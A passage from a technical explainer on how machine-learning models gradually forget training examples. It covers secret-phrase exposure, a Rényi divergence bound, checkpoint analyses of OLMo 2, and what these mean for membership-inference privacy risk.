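A speech recognition model trained on secret phrases, each repeated 20 times, until update 50,000, then continued training without them. Over the next 10,000 updates, the phrases' exposure, which measures how highly a secret ranks among all possible alternatives, fell from 14.0 to 5.6, making a phrase about 330 times harder to guess. After another 40,000 updates, exposure was close to 2, only slightly above the level for phrases the model had never seen. Results for a language model with 110 million parameters returned to chance level within 10,000 updates.

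Repetition slowed forgetting in an image classifier. Examples processed ten times were still easier to detect after roughly 20,000 updates than examples processed once were after 200. Hard examples also stayed detectable for longer. Even in a long training run, the people most at risk are therefore still those with unusual or repeated data.

Jagielski and colleagues proved a version of this for a very simple model that estimates the average of normally distributed data. They compared two training runs, one that began with an update on an example v and one that began with an update on its opposite, −v. After k updates in total on randomly drawn data, a standard measure of how well anyone could tell the two resulting models apart, the Rényi divergence, is at most

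(2α / k) · vᵀΣ⁻¹v

Here α is a setting of the measure and Σ is the covariance of the data. The last factor is larger for more unusual examples. The limit shrinks more and more slowly as training continues. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 updates halves it, and halving it again takes another 2,000 updates.

The protection depends on the attacker not knowing the other data. An attacker who knew every other example and the exact order of training could repeat the training with and without the target example and compare the results. In a small experiment, after 95 epochs, this attack was still right 97% of the time about an example from the fifth epoch. Few real attackers know that much, but forgetting doesn't guarantee privacy the way differential privacy does.

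### Why the final model hides the forgetting

In the OLMo 2 experiment, documents inserted early in mid-training left about as strong a trace in the final model as documents inserted near the end. This seemed at first to show no forgetting. Banaei and colleagues found the explanation by measuring each document's trace across checkpoints, starting when it was inserted.

| Time of insertion | Gain at the first checkpoint afterwards | Share remaining at the end | Gain remaining at the end |
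|---|---|---|---|
| Before update 4,000 | 0.084 | 21% | about 0.018 |
| After update 20,000 | 0.022 | 82% | about 0.018 |

A document that appeared early in training at first left a trace almost four times as strong as a late document did. Most of that early trace then faded, while the late document's trace barely weakened, so the two were about equal by the end.

The learning rate produces this coincidence. It falls steadily to zero during mid-training, so an early update moves the parameters much further than a late one, but the many updates that follow are large enough to erase much of its effect. Near the end, the model learns little from any document, but the remaining updates are too few and too small to erase much of it. With another learning-rate schedule, the two effects might not cancel.

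Jagielski and colleagues had seen the second part of this in their image classifier, whose learning rate fell to a tenth of its value at epoch 60. The classifier forgot examples it was trained on just before the drop more slowly than those it was trained on just after, because the smaller updates after the drop could not easily undo a large one.

The 21% is an upper limit because checkpoints were 1,000 updates apart. The first measurement came an average of 495 updates after the model trained on the document, and some of the trace had probably faded by then. Across all documents, 68% of the peak remained after 1,000 to 2,000 updates, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000.

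A later checkpoint can therefore reveal less about a text that the model does not see again. The diffusion models showed the opposite pattern because their training examples repeated so soon. With 128 images per update, a training set of 25,000 images repeats about every 195 updates, which leaves very little time for forgetting. In the single-epoch GPT-2 runs, texts from late in training tended to be easier to detect than earlier ones, which fits this explanation.

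For the same reason, published intermediate checkpoints may reveal more about some documents than the final model does. The evidence for this is indirect, because a larger average trace does not guarantee a more successful attack, and the scores of unrelated documents may also vary more early in training.

Developers also shouldn't count on later training to remove the remaining membership signal. Banaei and colleagues put both of their models through the full official post-training that turns OLMo 2 1B into an assistant. Afterward, the average gain from a single exposure was still 89% of its earlier size, and the AUC with the ideal reference had fallen only from 0.767 to 0.697.
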